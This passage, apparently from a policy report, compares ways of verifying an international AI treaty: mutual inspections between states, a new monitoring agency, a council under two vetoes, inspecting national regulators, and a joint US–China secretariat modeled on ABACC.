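If every state inspects every other, n states have n(n − 1) inspecting relations. Suppose each state may make 18 visits a year to each of the others, the New START quota, and compare this with an agency that visits each state 18 times:

| States | Inspecting relations | Visits each state receives | All visits, if states inspect each other | All visits, if one agency inspects |
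|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 18 | 36 | 36 |
| 4 | 12 | 54 | 216 | 72 |
| 10 | 90 | 162 | 1,620 | 180 |

With ten states, the total is more than half the number of inspections the IAEA carries out worldwide. Each host would also show its data centers to nine foreign governments, any of which might pass on what it learned.

The real numbers would be smaller, because only a few countries have enough chips for a forbidden training run. If three of the ten did, there would be 27 pairs of inspector and host. States can also limit the visits each host must accept and divide them up, as they did under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Nine states sharing 18 visits to the United States would get two each. If the United States had 100 sites and five were in violation, one state's two visits would have a 10 percent chance of finding a violation, compared with 64 percent for all 18.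 Each state would therefore depend mostly on reports from the other eight. Allies may be willing to do that, but rivals would have reason to doubt an accusation from a state with a stake in the outcome.

### What states chose between 1959 and 2015

The best figures on how states have handled this come from the Uppsala dataset of treaties mentioned at the start. Two teams analyzed its 99 verification mechanisms at a research event in April 2026. A mechanism is one method of checking, so a treaty can have several. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, found that 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-state agreements used the parties' own inspectors. In agreements among more states, 53 percent did, 26 percent used a body that the treaty had created, and 21 percent used an outside body. These percentages give the following approximate numbers:

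| Who inspects | Mechanisms between two states | Mechanisms among more states | Challenge verifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 58 | 20 | 4 |
| An institution | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Total | 61 | 38 | 13 |

Chennery and colleagues count 31 agreements in the database, while Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari count 33 treaties in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*. Neither team explains the difference, but it doesn't affect the percentages because both count 99 mechanisms.

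Institutions account for 21 percent of the mechanisms but 69 percent of the challenge verifications. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters most when relations are adversarial. But institutions are also common in agreements among many states, which may include challenge inspections for other reasons, such as the weaker members' lack of spy satellites. Thirteen cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

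The figures also don't show what worked better, because a treaty counts the same whether its inspectors uncovered cheating, missed it or never visited. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states have not used formal challenge inspections when the suspected violator had a great power as its patron. Most two-state treaties used national inspectors, but that doesn't show how a neutral agency would have performed, since governments hardly ever tried one.

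### A new agency with automatic triggers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new agency for an AI treaty among many states, with three layers of checks. A global network would continuously collect data on electricity supply, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with measurements that companies volunteered. Inspectors would make routine visits to the most important sites and investigate anomalies or requests from member states. Finally, some unusual patterns of computation would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, even if no government made an accusation.

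The agency would take its structure from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, partly because that body has experience with private industry. Its monitoring network would be modeled on the nuclear test ban's, which has 337 facilities. In the Uppsala data, institutions use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues consider this a reason to make remote monitoring the main layer.

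The triggers would help when governments prefer to keep quiet about a suspected violation, because nobody would have to accuse the host. If the network watched 1,000 data centers, and each had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each month, the agency would make about 120 visits a year to innocent hosts. A visit would then carry little stigma, so hosts should be more willing to accept it. The parties would still have to agree on the triggers, and a state with something to hide would argue for insensitive ones. It could also refuse to admit the inspectors after an alarm.

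Remote data are also too coarse to show what the chips at a declared site are computing. A trigger based on computation would need equipment inside the building, and the host and the agency would have to agree on that equipment, just as two rival states would.

### A common body under two vetoes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's November 2025 draft agreement would make the United States and China the first members of an Executive Council, which would appoint and could dismiss the head of a Coalition Technical Body. This body would track chips, check how companies use them, oversee the restrictions on research and collect information from member states. Its head could change some technical limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

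Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, and the council can take new action only by consensus. The council also approves challenge inspections, and if the consensus rule applied to them, either power could block an inspection of its own sites. A council of two is much closer to the missile treaties' commissions than to the IAEA's Board of Governors, to which the draft compares it. The IAEA board has 35 members, and no single state can veto its findings.

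The common body would set technical rules, but the United States and China would not have to rely on it to judge each other, because each would also carry out its own checks. The draft cites the INF and START treaties as precedents for leaving verification to the parties, and explains that this takes little autonomy from the two powers and doesn't interfere with their intelligence gathering.

The council can invite selected states to its discussions, show them sensitive information and admit new members, but a member state without a council seat has no vote on the limits it must obey. States that don't join would lose access to advanced AI chips. The prospect of losing chips might persuade many governments to join, but it wouldn't give them a reason to believe what the council told them about the United States or China.

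### Inspecting the regulator instead of the data center

Harack and colleagues distinguish between direct and indirect verification. In direct verification, a state or an international agency examines the activity itself, for instance by checking the chips in an American data center. In indirect verification, another regulator oversees the activity, and an agency might check whether American law contains the agreed rules and whether American officials enforce them, much as international bodies do in aviation and shipping. States can also send experts to assess each other's systems, which Harack and colleagues call peer certification. Members of the Financial Action Task Force do this for rules against money laundering.

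Inspecting states would probably prefer the direct method because it gives them more reliable information, while hosts would prefer the indirect one because it keeps foreigners away from their secrets. Harack and colleagues assume direct verification in most of their analysis but don't recommend either method. They also take no position on whether AI agreements need an international institution. They think institutions are most useful when three or more states have to follow a complicated procedure together.

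*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) combines the two methods in stages. An International AI Agency would first help national institutes test models and agree on safeguards. It would then monitor whether countries applied the safeguards, and only in the last stage try out inspections of data centers. Countries would need certified domestic rules to import the most advanced chips.

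Indirect verification works well if the main danger is a company breaking the rules without its government's knowledge, but badly if the government itself may be running a secret project, which is what the United States and China would suspect of each other. A foreign expert could find that China's AI regulator had good laws and capable staff, and still learn nothing about a military data center the regulator was not allowed to enter.

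Belfield's agency might also struggle to gain China's trust. It would grow partly out of a network of institutes from the United States and its allies, so China could object to it as the Soviet Union once objected to Euratom. Losing imported chips would also be a weaker threat to a country that made its own.

### Why some would start with two states

Chennery and colleagues used the same database as Andersson Sundén and colleagues but recommend a different first step. They would begin with agreements between two governments to oversee AI laboratories, and lay the groundwork for an international inspectorate in the meantime. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think exchanges between two states will not be enough for a technology used around the world. Both teams eventually want an international body, so they differ mostly on timing.

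There are good reasons to start with just the United States and China. They are home to most of the leading developers, and each would want evidence from its own people whatever an agency reported. Two parties can also change the rules faster than fifty. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, AI's abilities change every 6 to 24 months, whereas the inspection procedures of the 1997 chemical weapons treaty have largely remained adequate. Belfield expects international institutions for AI to take years or decades to build.

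However, an arrangement between two states may never grow into a larger one. American and Russian officers inspected each other's missile bases for more than thirty years, and their governments never transferred the inspections to an international body. Once the two leading AI powers had the access they wanted, they would have little reason to share it with other states.

A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers even a binding agreement between two states too ambitious for now. It recommends that the United States and China improve AI safety separately but in parallel. Neither would have to admit the other's inspectors, but each would have to judge the other's progress mostly from outside.

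Governments currently have forums for discussing AI but no inspectorate. The United States and China have formally turned their AI talks into a bilateral mechanism, according to Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026). The American think tank IFP recommends that Washington use the talks to prepare verification measures and work out guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI's abilities. The United Nations held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in the summer of 2026, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports. All 193 member states were invited to the discussion.

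### A common secretariat with rival inspectors

The two states could also share a secretariat that sends American inspectors to Chinese data centers and Chinese inspectors to American ones. ABACC works this way for nuclear material. The inspectors would still come from the side with a reason to find fault, but they would all follow the same procedures and report to the secretariat, which could also keep the equipment, train the staff and compare both countries' records.

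The secretariat would also be well suited to work that the technical designs leave to others. For example, if the computers in the sealed room disagreed, it could send a mixed team to investigate. It could also keep spare equipment under both sides' seals. The inspectors would still handle only hashes and verdicts wherever possible.

Shih and colleagues describe oversight, proofs and infrastructure as complementary approaches, and a secretariat could use all three. Its inspectors would check the building and the cables, taps would record the traffic, and cryptographic proofs could confirm particular computations if they became efficient enough. But some of these methods are more mature than others, and Shih and colleagues think finding arrangements that both countries accept will take more research, testing and consultation with governments and companies.

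Staff would be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical weapons organization at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers working on the most advanced AI at $500,000 to $3 million. Two hundred inspectors at the engineers' rates would cost $100 million to $600 million a year, which is at least 20 times ABACC's budget but still small compared with the price of large data centers. The agency should avoid the chemical weapons organization's seven-year limit on employment, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise.

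The commission above the secretariat is the hardest part to design. If it had two American and two Chinese members, they could deadlock over any serious accusation. A fifth member from a neutral country could break the tie, but would then decide every case on which the two sides disagreed, so both governments would again need a neutral judge they trusted.

The parties could avoid some deadlocks by making certain reports automatic. If a host failed to bring the stored data for a sample to the sealed room within ten days, for example, the secretariat would have to tell all parties, without a vote, that it could not verify the sample. It would not accuse anyone of cheating. The IAEA's board can make a similar finding about nuclear material. An automatic report would prevent a host from using its seats on the commission to hide a refusal, though it wouldn't settle whether a disputed experiment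 broke the rules.

Third states would need some access of their own, because AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, which worked alongside ABACC from early on. Their engineers could hold some of the secretariat's posts, one of these states could supply the third computer in the sealed room, and they could receive the signed reports. The United States and China might resist, since each additional government is another possible source of leaks. But without outsiders, the secretariat's reports of no violations would do little to reassure anyone who suspected that the two powers had made a deal.

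A joint secretariat also requires both governments to want it to succeed, as Argentina and Brazil did. Rival governments could find out how well their engineers work together before agreeing on any limits. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies verification methods and shared protocols as suitable subjects for joint research between rivals. American and Chinese engineers could start with a small data center that held no secret models, install both sides' taps there, and let each team try to cheat the other.
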